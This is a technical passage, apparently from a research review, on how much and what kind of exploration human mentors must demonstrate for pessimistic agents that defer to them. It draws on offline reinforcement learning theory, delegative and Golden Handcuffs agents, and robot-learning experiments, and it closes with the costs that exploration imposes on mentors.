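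These counts take the observed average as given. If the true average is 0.8, the observed average will be lower about half the time, so after 150 trials the agent has only about an even chance of switching. After around 600 trials, the chance is at least 95%. An agent that checks after every trial and switches as soon as the results allow has more than a 5% risk of being misled, so it needs a somewhat larger penalty.

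The count is high because the agent assumes nothing about the rewards except that they lie between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that it has only two world-models, and in both the alternative gives a reward of either 1 or 0. In the first model, which has a weight of 0.9, the reward is 1 in 80% of trials, and in the second it is 1 in 60% of trials. If the first model is true, an agent with β = 0.95 needs only about ten trials on average before it can disregard the second. But to get this lower count, the designers had to rule out every other possibility in advance.

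### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from a fixed set of data and cannot run trials of their own. A pessimistic agent between handovers is in a similar position. The field's theorems extend the two-action calculation to many situations and to actions with lasting effects.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyses an agent that subtracts a penalty like the one above from each action's estimated reward and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty formula has ln(2|A|/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), where |A| is the number of actions, because the guarantee must cover all the actions at once. This raises the count in the example from 150 to about 220. An action that nobody has tried gets an estimated reward of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it ranks below any action with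 reasonable evidence behind it.

They also show that, without a penalty, an agent that picks the action with the highest average can lose nearly 0.3 per decision, even with 500 or more observations, about 90% of them of the best action. This happens when an inferior action appears in the record only once or twice and happened to give a high reward. A mentor who tries many actions once each could therefore mislead an ordinary learner, while a pessimistic learner would mostly ignore those trials.

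How large the record must be depends on how well it matches the target policy, the one the agent might adopt. Researchers measure the match with the concentrability coefficient, C. For each combination of situation and action, they divide its frequency under the target policy by its frequency in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the target policy always takes the alternative, C is 100 when the mentor takes it in 1% of decisions and 10 when the mentor takes it in 10%. The 15,000 decisions in the example are the 150 trials multiplied by a C of 100. If the mentor never takes the alternative, C is infinite and more data of the same kind won't help.

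The coefficient grows quickly with the number of unusual steps in a plan. Suppose a plan needs three unusual actions in a row, and the mentor takes the right one 10% of the time at each step. The mentor completes the plan once in 1,000 attempts, so C is about 1,000. If the mentor instead decides at the start of each attempt whether to carry out the whole plan, and does so 10% of the time, C falls to about 10.

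Many earlier results required the data to cover every policy the agent might consider, so a mentor would have had to demonstrate even terrible ones. Jin, Yang and Wang showed in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) that pessimism removes this requirement. Suppose the penalties are large enough that the agent never overestimates a plan. The plan it chooses then earns at least its reduced estimate, which is at least as high as the best policy's because the agent picks the plan with the highest reduced estimate. The best policy's reduced estimate is below its true value by at most twice the sum of the penalties along its path, so the agent's loss can't exceed that amount. Poor coverage elsewhere doesn't raise this limit, because a large penalty on some other action only makes the agent less likely to choose it.

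When every action has a fixed result, each step on the best path adds an amount proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the step appears in the record. In a five-step plan where four steps appear 9,999 times each and the fifth appears 24 times, the familiar steps add 0.01 each and the fifth adds 0.2, five-sixths of the total. So the mentor should concentrate on the step that its habits leave out. Its ordinary work can supply the others, provided the agent can combine steps from separate runs.

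Rashidinejad and colleagues worked out how fast the loss falls as the number of observations, N, grows, and the smallest loss any method could achieve in the hardest environments. In the table, which omits constants and logarithms, S is the number of situations and γ is the discount factor.

| Setting | Loss that the pessimistic agent can guarantee | Loss that no method can beat in the worst case |
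|---|---|---|
| One situation, C at least 2 | √(C/N) | √(C/N) |
| Several situations, no lasting effects | √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N |
| Actions with lasting effects, C at least 1 + 1/N | √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

In the first row, trials that are ten times rarer require ten times as much data for the same loss. If C is below 2, the mentor takes the best action more than half of the time, and an agent facing a single situation can do much better by copying the mentor's most frequent choice, since its expected loss then falls exponentially with N. Copying fails completely once C exceeds 2. C usually does exceed 2 in mentor exploration, because the mentor still takes the habitual action more often than the better one.

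The two columns of the last row differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the number of observations needed, which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap. They prove that about SC/((1 − γ)³Δ²) observations are enough to come within Δ of the best total reward, and that in the worst case no method can manage with fewer, apart from logarithmic factors. (Their version of C is slightly smaller than the usual one.)

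With 100 situations, γ at 0.99, C at 10 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the maximum, the formula gives ten million observations, compared with 100 billion under the earlier guarantee. Raising C to 100 increases the formula's figure to 100 million. These figures leave out constants and describe the hardest environments, so they are not forecasts, but they show how many more observations are needed when the mentor tries things less often.

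The new guarantee also holds for small records. The best earlier method for this setting reached the same rate only after about SC/(1 − γ)⁵ observations, or ten trillion in the example with C at 10. Li and colleagues extend the guarantee to small records partly by using a penalty that shrinks when results vary little. In the two-action example, if the agent knew that the alternative's rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.1, a penalty of this kind would reduce the number of trials needed from 150 to about 22.

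No algorithm can do without coverage altogether. Jin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is some environment and record in which the loss averages at least a fixed fraction of the summed uncertainty along the best path. Their guarantee for the pessimistic agent allows the mentor to choose each trial based on earlier results, whereas Rashidinejad and colleagues assume independent observations from a fixed mixture of situations and actions.

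### Letting the agent repeat the mentor's trials

In these calculations the mentor carries out all 150 trials. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that can take over most of them. She assumes that the advisor, her word for the mentor, never takes an action that leads into a trap. Once the agent knows that the advisor would sometimes take an action in a given state, it can treat that action as safe and try it to learn how good it is.

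Kosoy also requires that, in every state, there is at least one long-term optimal action that the advisor takes with probability greater than ε. Her earlier forum post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, used a slightly looser condition, requiring only some chance of a nearly optimal action. The advisor can otherwise be quite unskilled. If all the actions are safe and ε is below one divided by the number of actions, an advisor who picks at random qualifies.

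The agent starts with N hypotheses, each pairing a possible environment with a possible advisor. It divides time into intervals and chooses a policy for each one by Thompson sampling. Before every action, it checks its remaining hypotheses. If any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action in that state, the agent lets the advisor decide. If the advisor takes the action, the agent eliminates every hypothesis that ruled it out. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, because otherwise a very unlikely hypothesis could keep it deferring indefinitely.

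An advisor who takes the better action in 1% of decisions produces the first example after an average of about 100 handovers in that state, whereas the earlier mentor needed 15,000 decisions to produce 150 examples. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that whatever the advisor does is safe, which is harder to guarantee when the advisor deliberately tries unusual things.

Kosoy measures regret as a share of the maximum possible reward and shows that it is at most a constant multiplied by

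(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ))^(1/4),

where |A| is the number of actions and t reflects how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. A horizon 10,000 times longer reduces the bound on regret by a factor of ten. Total regret, before dividing by the maximum, still grows with the horizon, as its three-quarter power. Meanwhile the number of handovers grows only as its fourth root.

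As good examples become rarer, the bounds on regret and handovers grow less than proportionally. With two actions, reducing ε from 10% to 1% raises 1/ε + |A| from 12 to 102. The bound on regret becomes about 1.7 times as large, and the scale of the bound on handovers becomes about five times as large. But the theorem applies only if the horizon is long enough, and the minimum horizon becomes ten times as long.

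The number of hypotheses matters much more. Increasing it from 10 to 100 multiplies the regret bound by about 38, so an agent with many world-models could have a very weak guarantee even if its mentor explores often. Kosoy's proof doesn't cover infinite sets of hypotheses or states, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent considers infinitely many world-models.

A mentor can meet the condition on ε by exploring. If the mentor explores in 11% of decisions and divides those decisions equally among ten safe alternatives, each alternative has a probability of 1.1%. The condition then holds at ε = 1% whenever one of the ten is the best action, even if the mentor doesn't know which one. But in the earlier post, Kosoy called a version of her requirements "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe.

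### Counting precedents

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns the first time an event happens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove something more detailed about the Golden Handcuffs agent, which limits later occurrences as well. Their Corollary 6 states that the agent's own policy can cause the nth occurrence of an event E only if

n · log₂²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C).

On the left, n counts all occurrences of E, whoever caused the earlier ones. On the right, −L is the huge negative reward that the agent's world-models allow for, and K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that determines whether E has just happened. Here C is a fixed constant that depends on neither E nor L, and it is unrelated to the concentrability coefficient.

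The left side comes from the bits needed to write down a number. The agent's world-models include programs like the altered model in Cohen and Hutter's proof, except that the disaster begins at the nth occurrence of E. Such a program has to contain n, which takes roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂(n + 1) bits, and each extra bit halves the program's prior weight. A disaster at the 37th occurrence therefore gets less prior weight than one at the first. As n grows, the weight of these hypotheses shrinks until even a loss of L doesn't deter the agent.

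If the right side is 1,000, n must be at least 37, so mentors have to cause the first 36 occurrences. If it is 10,000, n must be at least 179. These figures are illustrative, since C is unknown. The corollary also gives only a minimum, so even after 36 precedents in the first case, the agent may still prefer to do something else.

The count is very sensitive to how simple the event is. Suppose one event gives a right side of 1,000. An event that takes three more bits to describe gives 125, and the minimum n drops to 11. If an event takes ten more bits than the first, the right side falls below 1, and the corollary doesn't rule out the agent being the first to cause it. Actions that are new in some simple way therefore need the most demonstrations from the mentor. One bridge crossing can belong to several such events, such as "the van is on a bridge" and "the van has left the city", and each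 has its own count.

Designers who want stronger protection can raise L, but this also weakens the guarantee on performance. Ebtekar and Cohen's Theorem 1 limits the sum, over the first T steps, of the squared amounts by which the agent falls short of its best mentor. One term in the limit is

4(L + 2)² · ln(1/w) · T^(2/3) / s²,

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and s is the smallest share of random handovers among the mentors being compared. When L is already large, making it ten times larger multiplies this term by about 100.

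This is the part of the bound that grows with the inverse square of a mentor's share, so with k equally weighted mentors it grows as k². Divided by T, it falls only as T^(-1/3), so an agent with ten mentors instead of one might need a million times as many steps to bring this part of its average squared shortfall down to the same level. This is an upper limit, and real agents could do much better. Still, a large team of mentors with different habits widens coverage but makes the guarantee of quick learning much weaker.

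### Similar situations

The number of trials becomes unmanageable if every situation needs its own. At 150 trials each, 1,000 bridges would take 150,000 crossings. If the agent sorts the bridges into ten kinds and treats bridges of the same kind alike, 1,500 crossings are enough.

Jin and colleagues give an exact version of this saving for environments where the expected reward and the probability of each next state depend linearly on a known list of features. The penalty for an action depends on how well past trials cover its features, even if nobody has taken that action in that situation before. It grows with the number of features but doesn't depend on the number of situations.

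Suppose two features describe a crossing, one for a heavy load and one for a wet road. After 100 trials with a heavy load on a dry road, the uncertainty about that case, before scaling, is about 0.1. For a light load on a wet road, it is still 1. A crossing that scores 0.7 on both features has an uncertainty of 0.70, nearly all of it from the untested wet road. If the mentor then makes 100 crossings with light loads on wet roads, the uncertainty for the combined crossing falls to about 0.1, even though nobody has yet taken a heavy load across a wet road.

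This works only if the effects of load and rain are additive. If a heavy van skids only when the road is wet, the linear model is wrong and the small penalty is unjustified. Sorting bridges into kinds carries the same risk, because a good average for one kind can hide a single weak bridge.

Similarity also affects how often Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help, because the number of requests depends on how many clearly different situations the environment contains. If situations vary along one dimension and an answer remains useful over a tenth of the range, ten answers cover everything. Three independent dimensions require 1,000 answers, and six require a million. How much generalisation reduces the number of requests therefore depends on whether the designers can identify the few features that matter.

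### What the mentor knows and the agent does not

More trials make an average more precise, but they don't correct a misleading record. Suppose a driver hears the wind forecast on the radio each morning and crosses the bridge only if the day will be calm, but the agent can't hear the radio. Half of all days are calm. The bridge earns 0.9 on calm days and 0.3 on windy ones, while the usual road always earns 0.7.

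After 150 of the driver's habitual crossings, the agent sees an average of 0.9 and subtracts a penalty of 0.1. The resulting 0.8 is higher than the road's value, so the agent starts to cross every day and earns 0.6 on average. Watching 10,000 crossings would only make it more confident, because the penalty accounts for chance error in the sample, not for the driver's reasons for choosing those days.

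Jin and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that, apart from chance, results depend only on the recorded situation and action. Kosoy's advisor chooses according to a state that the agent also sees, and Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors choose according to the shared history. None of these guarantees would protect an agent whose mentor acts on information the agent doesn't have, such as something heard on the radio.

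Randomised trials avoid the bias. If the driver tosses a coin to decide whether to cross, calm and windy days appear in their true proportions, the bridge averages about 0.6, and the agent keeps to the road. Only crossings decided by a coin toss count towards the total. A driver who crosses by habit on every calm day and tosses a coin on one morning in ten makes hundreds of crossings a year, but the agent can safely average fewer than 20 of them.

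Randomising throws away what the driver knew. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, studied this loss in a simulated medical case. At each visit, a physician decides whether to give a patient a drug. She knows the patient's hormone level, mood and economic circumstances, while the agent sees only the hormone level. An agent with a complete model of the environment did no better than random treatment when it ignored the physician. An agent that treated her intended decision as one more observation did better than every other policy tested, even though her own decisions were worse than random.

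The second agent succeeded because the human's intentions carried information about the hidden facts, even when those intentions were poor decisions. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an agent loses nothing by ignoring a human's intentions if it can see everything that influences the human. They didn't test whether an agent learns more from randomised demonstrations than from habitual ones.

In the bridge example, the driver could say each morning which route she would choose. The agent could then earn 0.8 on average by crossing only when she would have crossed, and it could learn this policy from the record of her habitual driving alone. It would need randomised trials only to find out whether her judgement could be improved, for instance if she avoids the bridge in harmless light winds. In these trials, the driver would state her intention and then let a coin decide the route, a procedure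 known as counterfactual randomisation. The agent would still need to hear her intention every morning as long as it could not hear the forecast itself.

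## Does varied demonstration help in practice?

Learners usually perform better after watching more varied demonstrations, often by a wide margin, but most of the learners in these experiments are not pessimistic. Some are imitators, which copy what a demonstrator did in similar situations without estimating rewards. Others are offline reinforcement learners, only some of which are pessimistic. None of these experiments paired a deliberately exploring mentor with a pessimistic agent that defers. The Mentee test had a wandering mentor and a learner that deferred, but Mentee isn't pessimistic.

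The two kinds of agent also fail differently when coverage is poor. In a situation nobody has demonstrated, an imitator still picks an action, often a bad one, whereas a pessimistic agent would decline the plan or hand over control. If varied demonstrations raise an imitator's success rate, they would probably let a pessimistic agent act in more situations without its mentor. This is an inference from how the agents work, and these experiments did not measure it.

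### Drivers who never leave the lane

The problem appeared early in research on self-driving vehicles. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a modified Chevy van from less than five minutes of human driving. The network was trained to match the driver's steering from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. But a competent driver stays in the centre of the road, so the training data had no examples of how to recover when the van had strayed. Pomerleau also worried that a long straight stretch would make the network forget what it had learned about curves.

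As a first remedy, he considered having the driver swerve on purpose. In a later chapter, *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, he explained why he rejected it. Somebody would have to switch learning off each time the driver left the road and on again for the return, or the network would learn to leave the road as well as return to it. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

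Pomerleau created the variety in software instead. A program shifted each camera image to the left and right, seven times each way in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the steering direction to suit each new position. Networks trained this way drove on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a highway, for up to half a mile at a time. The 1991 paper doesn't compare them with a network that saw only the original images, so it doesn't show how much the shifting helped.

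The artificial images also caused a problem. A shifted image includes a strip of ground that the camera never saw, and the first method of filling this strip smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear indicated the correct steering direction, so the network learned to depend on it and then drove poorly on real images, which had no smears. A more realistic method of filling the strip reduced the average steering error on 100 test images from 3.5 units to 2.2.

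The network could also learn to rely on the wrong feature from real images. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described a network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in the direction it was trained in but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer by the ditch.

A pessimistic agent would get less from shifted images than from real swerves. A geometric calculation supplies what a driver should do from the new position, but nobody observes what happens next. The images would make the agent less pessimistic only if its designers had already built it to treat the calculation as reliable.

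In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) collected real recoveries by having a program gradually push the steering to one side while the driver corrected it. These disturbances took up about 12 minutes of a two-hour drive in a simulated town. The program recorded the driver's steering separately from the disturbance, so the network could train on the correction alone, and nobody had to switch learning on and off.

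Codevilla and colleagues tested the network on 50 trips of at least 1 km in the training town and 50 in a town not used in training. They also trained a one-fifth scale truck on two hours of driving in a residential area and tested it on a route with 14 intersections. The table compares their best design with the same design trained without the disturbed driving.

| Test | With disturbed driving | Without it |
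|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, training town | 88% | 56% |
| Trips completed, new town | 64% | 22% |
| Distance between infractions, training town | 2.34 km | 1.31 km |
| Distance between infractions, new town | 1.18 km | 0.54 km |
| Turns missed, truck | 0% | 24.4% |
| Human interventions per run, truck | 0.67 | 8.67 |

Even if the second network had a tenth less training data, that would hardly explain a fall from 88% to 56%. However, the driver found the strongly disturbed stretches "quite exhausting".

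Random changes to the training images mattered as well as recoveries. The program changed the images' brightness and contrast, blurred them or blanked out patches. Without these changes, the network still completed 80% of trips in the training town but none in the new one.

The disturbed driving includes precedents for drifting slightly off course and recovering. With these in its record, a pessimistic agent might keep control after a small drift instead of handing over. It would still have no precedents for a road that the driver never took.

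### Matching the disturbance to the learner's mistakes

A disturbance can be too weak to teach anything or too strong for the demonstrator to correct. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, proposed a way to choose its size and direction. They call the mentor a supervisor, and the method works as follows:

1. The supervisor gives a first batch of demonstrations.
2. The robot trains an imitation of the supervisor on them.
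3. A program compares the imitation's choice with the supervisor's at every recorded step. The differences give an estimate of the robot's likely errors.
4. The program rescales this estimate to match a guess at how large the trained robot's errors will be when it acts alone.
5. The supervisor gives another batch of demonstrations while the program adds random noise of this size and direction to the controls. The robot learns the supervisor's intended controls, including the corrections, from both batches together.

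The program can repeat steps 3 to 5 as often as the supervisor's time allows. The estimate in step 3 is simple when the list of actions is fixed. If the imitation disagrees with the supervisor on 5 of 100 steps, the program replaces the supervisor's action with a random alternative on 5% of steps.

The noise has a mathematical justification. Suppose each step's error is between 0 and 1 and a run lasts T steps. The robot's total error on its own runs can differ from its total error on the supervisor's runs by at most T√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of runs differ. If the robot might do something that the supervisor never does, D is infinite and the bound is useless. Gaussian noise gives every control some chance of appearing in the demonstrations, which makes D finite. The argument about coverage in offline learning is similar, because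 the concentrability coefficient C behaves in the same way as D.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART on a Toyota robot that had to push household items aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Four people with robotics experience each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions, so each policy learned from 40. The robot succeeded in 49% of tests after ordinary demonstrations and in 79% when the program multiplied the estimated error by three. With a multiplier of six, success fell to 72%, perhaps because the demonstrators struggled with so much noise.

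Noise that isn't matched to the learner's errors can do harm. In simulated walking tasks, adding untuned noise equally in every direction worked badly and produced unsafe policies. Laskey and colleagues also point out that noise won't help a robot that can already copy its supervisor perfectly.

On the walking tasks, DART and DAgger ended with similar performance. In DAgger, the learner acts and the supervisor marks what it should have done. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5% during training, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the supervisor. This supports leaving exploration to the mentor, at least for small mistakes, because a competent person can make them and recover while losing much less reward than a learner would.

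However, DART's noise keeps the mentor close to its habit. In the delivery example, it would teach the agent to steer back after drifting towards the kerb, but small steering errors would almost never take the van across a bridge. For a pessimistic agent, it might make more sense to direct the mentor towards plans that the agent would adopt if the results were good. DART doesn't do this because it trains an imitator, which has no such plans.

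### Free play

A demonstrator can cover more situations when given no task. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Lynch, Khansari and colleagues asked people to operate a simulated robot arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons, and to do whatever made them curious. People at play still act deliberately, for example by pressing a button they see or trying several ways of putting a block in a drawer.

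For the same collection time, play covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as expert demonstrations of 18 tasks, and 14.4 times as much as random movement. Even the task demonstrations therefore covered about 3.4 times as much as random movement. If the aim is to reach many different situations, a mentor who explores by following human curiosity may be far more informative than one who picks actions at random.

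The learner takes a short stretch of recorded play and treats the final situation as the goal. The recorded actions are then a correct way to reach that goal from the starting situation, so nobody has to label the data. Lynch and colleagues report that a single policy trained this way did substantially better on the 18 tasks than separate policies trained on expert demonstrations of each task. It also handled disturbances better and kept retrying after failures.

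Variety caused trouble here as well. If one person drops a ball into a cup and another bounces it in, an imitator that blends the two may fail at both. Lynch and colleagues therefore had the learner first identify which plan a stretch of play belongs to, then copy the actions for that plan. Their method cuts play into randomly chosen stretches of one or two seconds, which *PLATO* (2022) identified as a further limitation. *PLATO* instead picks out the moments when the robot interacts with an object, so that it can learn from longer stretches of varying length.

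A pessimistic agent is less likely to have trouble with conflicting methods, because it evaluates the result of each and doesn't have to average them. But play has no rewards, so somebody has to add them before the agent can tell a good result from a bad one. Curiosity also leads people to try many things a few times each, which may be too few tries for the agent to act on.

### Changing one thing at a time

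Planning which variations to demonstrate can save a lot of effort when a task has several features that change. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied features such as object type, table height and camera position. Five features with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations. The researchers asked whether a robot that had seen demonstrations of each value could handle combinations it had not seen.

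They compared several ways of choosing what to demonstrate. The names come from the shapes that the choices make on a grid.

| Strategy | What the demonstrator does | Combinations needed in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Show every combination | 1,024 |
| Stair | Change one feature at a time and keep each change while making the next | 16 |
| L | Change one feature, then return to the starting arrangement before changing another | 16 |
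| Diagonal | Change every feature at once, never repeating a value | 4 |

In a simulated pick-and-place task, the Stair, L and Diagonal strategies generally did better than combinations drawn at random, with the same number of demonstrations. On a real robot, a policy trained with one of these strategies succeeded in 59 of 90 tests of unseen combinations, compared with 22 for a policy trained on the same amount of data from a single arrangement.

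The robot also depended heavily on BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot data that Gao and colleagues had started from. Without it, the number of successes fell from 59 to 28. In entirely new surroundings, the best policy succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without the earlier data and 2.5% without variation in the new demonstrations. A mentor's few well-chosen changes may therefore be much more useful to an agent that has already learned roughly how the world works.

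The robot tried the unseen combinations, and a wrong guess led to a failed grasp. A pessimistic agent would try them only if it gave little weight to world-models in which two changes that are harmless separately, such as a heavy load and a wet road, are disastrous together. If its designers can't justify giving those models little weight, the mentor has to demonstrate at least some of the risky combinations directly.

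### A second person who interferes

The largest differences come from a robot experiment in *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025). One operator guided a robot to pick up a piece of fruit and place it on a plate, while a second deliberately made this harder by moving or turning the fruit just before the robot could grasp it, moving the plate, or changing the instruction halfway through. The first operator had to adapt, and sometimes failed and tried again.

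Huang and colleagues trained two versions of π0, a large model already trained on other robot data, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. One version learned from 80 disturbed episodes (96,000 frames) and the other from 120 ordinary episodes (90,000 frames). They left out all examples of placing a kiwi to test whether the robot could combine what it knew about kiwis with what it knew about placing fruit. They ran each task ten times.

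| Test | Disturbed demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table height | 100% | 47% |
| Second table height | 100% | 30% |
| Table height near the limit of the robot's reach | 72% | 13% |
| Fruit or plate moved during the task | 88% | 0% |
| One camera blacked out | 55% | 0% |

Across a mixture of still and changing scenes, the robot averaged 65% after training on about a fifth of the disturbed demonstrations, compared with 24% after training on all of the ordinary ones. With all of the disturbed demonstrations, it averaged 89%. The robot also learned to try again after closing its gripper on nothing, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to the operator's failures and retries during the disturbed episodes.

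The comparison has a serious weakness. The ordinary demonstrations always used the same table height and kept the fruit near the centre of the table, while the disturbed ones varied both. At the standard height, the robot with ordinary training picked up the fruit every time when it was near the centre, but failed every time when it could be anywhere in the work area. So the experiment shows that varied positions matter, but not that anybody has to interfere during the task. Moving the fruit and the table between ordinary episodes might have produced much of the same benefit, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

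Some tests also showed limits to the method. Both versions failed all ten attempts to place a kiwi from a central position at the most difficult height. The robot trained on disturbed demonstrations did noticeably worse when the instruction changed during a grasp than at other times. In a separate trial with a smaller model, disturbed demonstrations made the robot more robust overall, but its gripper oscillated when the height of the object varied. The researchers suspect that the model was too small to handle so many situations with such inconsistent actions. They described this trial without giving success rates.

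The second operator's interference would count as mentor exploration for a pessimistic agent. The agent's record would include misplaced fruit, dropped fruit and successful second attempts. From these it would learn that a failed grasp is recoverable, which a worst-case planner can't learn from watching only flawless work. But these mistakes did little harm, and a mentor couldn't safely demonstrate mistakes that are hard to undo.

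### Good data or broad data

Simulations let researchers separate coverage from trajectory quality, two properties that real demonstrations tend to mix. Researchers often measure coverage by counting the different pairs of situation and action in a record. Trajectory quality is the total reward of each recorded run, placed on a scale from the worst result to the best. A driver who always takes a good road to the depot produces high quality and low coverage, while one who wanders at random usually produces the reverse.

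*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) explains that, to do better than the policy that produced its data, a learner has to see some actions that policy would not normally take, many of which will be bad. Data from completely random behaviour isn't a good substitute, because it covers only the situations that random actions lead to.

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues took coverage much further by having agents explore simulated environments without reward. The researchers then added rewards for a task to the record and trained a new learner on it. With this exploratory data, ordinary learning algorithms with no protection against poor coverage matched or outperformed algorithms designed for fixed records. Broad data can thus reduce the need for pessimism. Adding rewards afterwards could also let an agent that plans for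 reward use records of free play.

Later work mostly agrees that coverage matters more than quality. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance generally improved as the data covered more situations, even though the recorded actions became worse. The paper argues that learners often fail because they meet unfamiliar situations when they act, and that broad data makes fewer situations unfamiliar. It recommends concentrating coverage on the situations the best policy would probably visit, which fits Jin and colleagues' theoretical result.

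*Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) reported a similar result in games with very many players. Performance correlated strongly with the data's coverage and more weakly with its quality, except when the data came entirely from experts or entirely from random play. Most mentors would fall between these extremes.

The most recent of these studies, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), trained a learner to schedule jobs so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Here too, coverage affected performance more than data quality did, and the learner could learn to produce effective schedules from random ones. Combining two sources of data covered more situation-action pairs than either source alone.

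However, scheduling is unusually favourable to random data. The reward at each step matches the final objective exactly, and every method of building a schedule takes the same number of steps. A bad choice makes the schedule longer but never ends the run early. In an environment with traps, random data would contain many short, disastrous runs and little information about what lies beyond the traps.

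Counting distinct pairs also doesn't show how often each one occurs, which matters to a pessimistic agent. A bridge that the driver crosses once adds as much to the count as one crossed 150 times. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* addresses part of this problem. It notes that coverage and quality together don't show whether the data gives enough support around the situations that a good policy would use, and it adds a separate measure of this local support.

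*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) did include a pessimistic learner. It compared two algorithms trained on the same kinds of data: DQN, which estimates the value of each action without pessimism, and CQL, which lowers its estimates for actions that the data doesn't support. DQN learned unreliably from high-quality data with poor coverage, and improved substantially in every environment when the data was more diverse. CQL already learned well from the high-quality data and gained little from the extra diversity.

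The data already contained highly rewarding behaviour for CQL to follow, whereas a mentor's habits may not include the best option. This result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that mentor exploration is wasted on a pessimistic agent.

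## What does exploring cost the mentor, and who pays?

A mentor who explores gives up reward, may get hurt, and spends time and attention. These burdens often fall on different people. In the delivery example, the company loses reward when a parcel arrives late, the driver risks injury on a weak bridge, and either may bear the cost of the extra hours. The benefit comes later and goes to whoever owns the agent.

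### Lost reward

Suppose the mentor's habit earns 0.7 per decision and there are 20 untried actions. Nineteen of them earn 0.5 on average and one earns 0.8, but nobody knows which. A pessimistic agent needs about 150 trials averaging 0.8 before it adopts the better action, so the mentor tries all 20 actions 150 times each. The poor actions lose 19 × 150 × 0.2 = 570 units of reward and the good one gains 150 × 0.1 = 15, a net loss of 555. The agent then earns an extra 0.1 per decision and recovers the loss after 5,550 decisions.

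Whether the trials are worthwhile depends on how far ahead one looks. If they fill the first 3,000 decisions, they are worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.99986, which means a planning horizon of about 7,000 decisions. With γ at 0.99, the agent cares mostly about the next few hundred decisions, so the trials could never be worthwhile by its own measure. The owner may still want them. Ebtekar and Cohen observe that designers may give an agent a short horizon because it is easier to work with, even though they want good long-term performance.

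The mentor can avoid much of the loss by giving up early on poor actions. The agent decides when to adopt an action by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the action's average. The mentor can decide when to drop one by adding the same penalty to the average and stopping once the total falls below 0.7. An action that averages 0.5 reaches this point after 38 trials.

| What the mentor does | Trials | Net reward lost | Decisions needed to recover it |
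|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every action 600 times | 12,000 | 2,220 | 22,200 |
| Tries every action 150 times | 3,000 | 555 | 5,550 |
| Drops each poor action after 38 trials and tries the good one 150 times | 872 | 129 | 1,294 |
| Also tests one action at a time and stops after finding the good one | 511 on average | 57 | 572 |

In the top row, the agent is at least 95% likely to switch, instead of about 50%. The bottom row burdens the mentor least, but a mentor who stops at the first improvement could miss a bigger one.

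These figures assume that the observed averages match the true ones. In practice, the mentor would keep trying some poor actions for longer because of lucky results. But the mentor can be much less cautious about dropping an action than the agent is about adopting one, because wrongly dropping an action only means missing an improvement. If every reward is 0 or 1, for example, the mentor could drop any action with fewer than 13 successes in its first 20 trials. This would remove about 87% of the poor actions, with only a 3% chance of removing the good one.

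### Exposure to harm

The reward may leave out some kinds of harm. Suppose each trial of an unfamiliar action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring the driver. Over 3,000 trials, the chance of at least one injury is 95%. Early stopping reduces this to 58% with 872 trials and 40% with 511. If the reward only measures delivery times, the 555 units don't include any of these injuries. The designers could improve the calculation by subtracting a penalty for each injury, but the driver would still be the one injured.

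Early stopping also can't prevent a disaster on the first trial. Exploration may endanger people other than the mentor, as it would have if Pomerleau's drivers had swerved on purpose in traffic.

### The mentor's time

Mentors spend time even when they lose no reward. Under the Golden Handcuffs schedule of random handovers, a handover starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. Near step 1,000,000, with γ at 0.99, the agent acts alone for an average of 99 steps and then a mentor acts for 230. The mentors therefore control about 70% of the steps.

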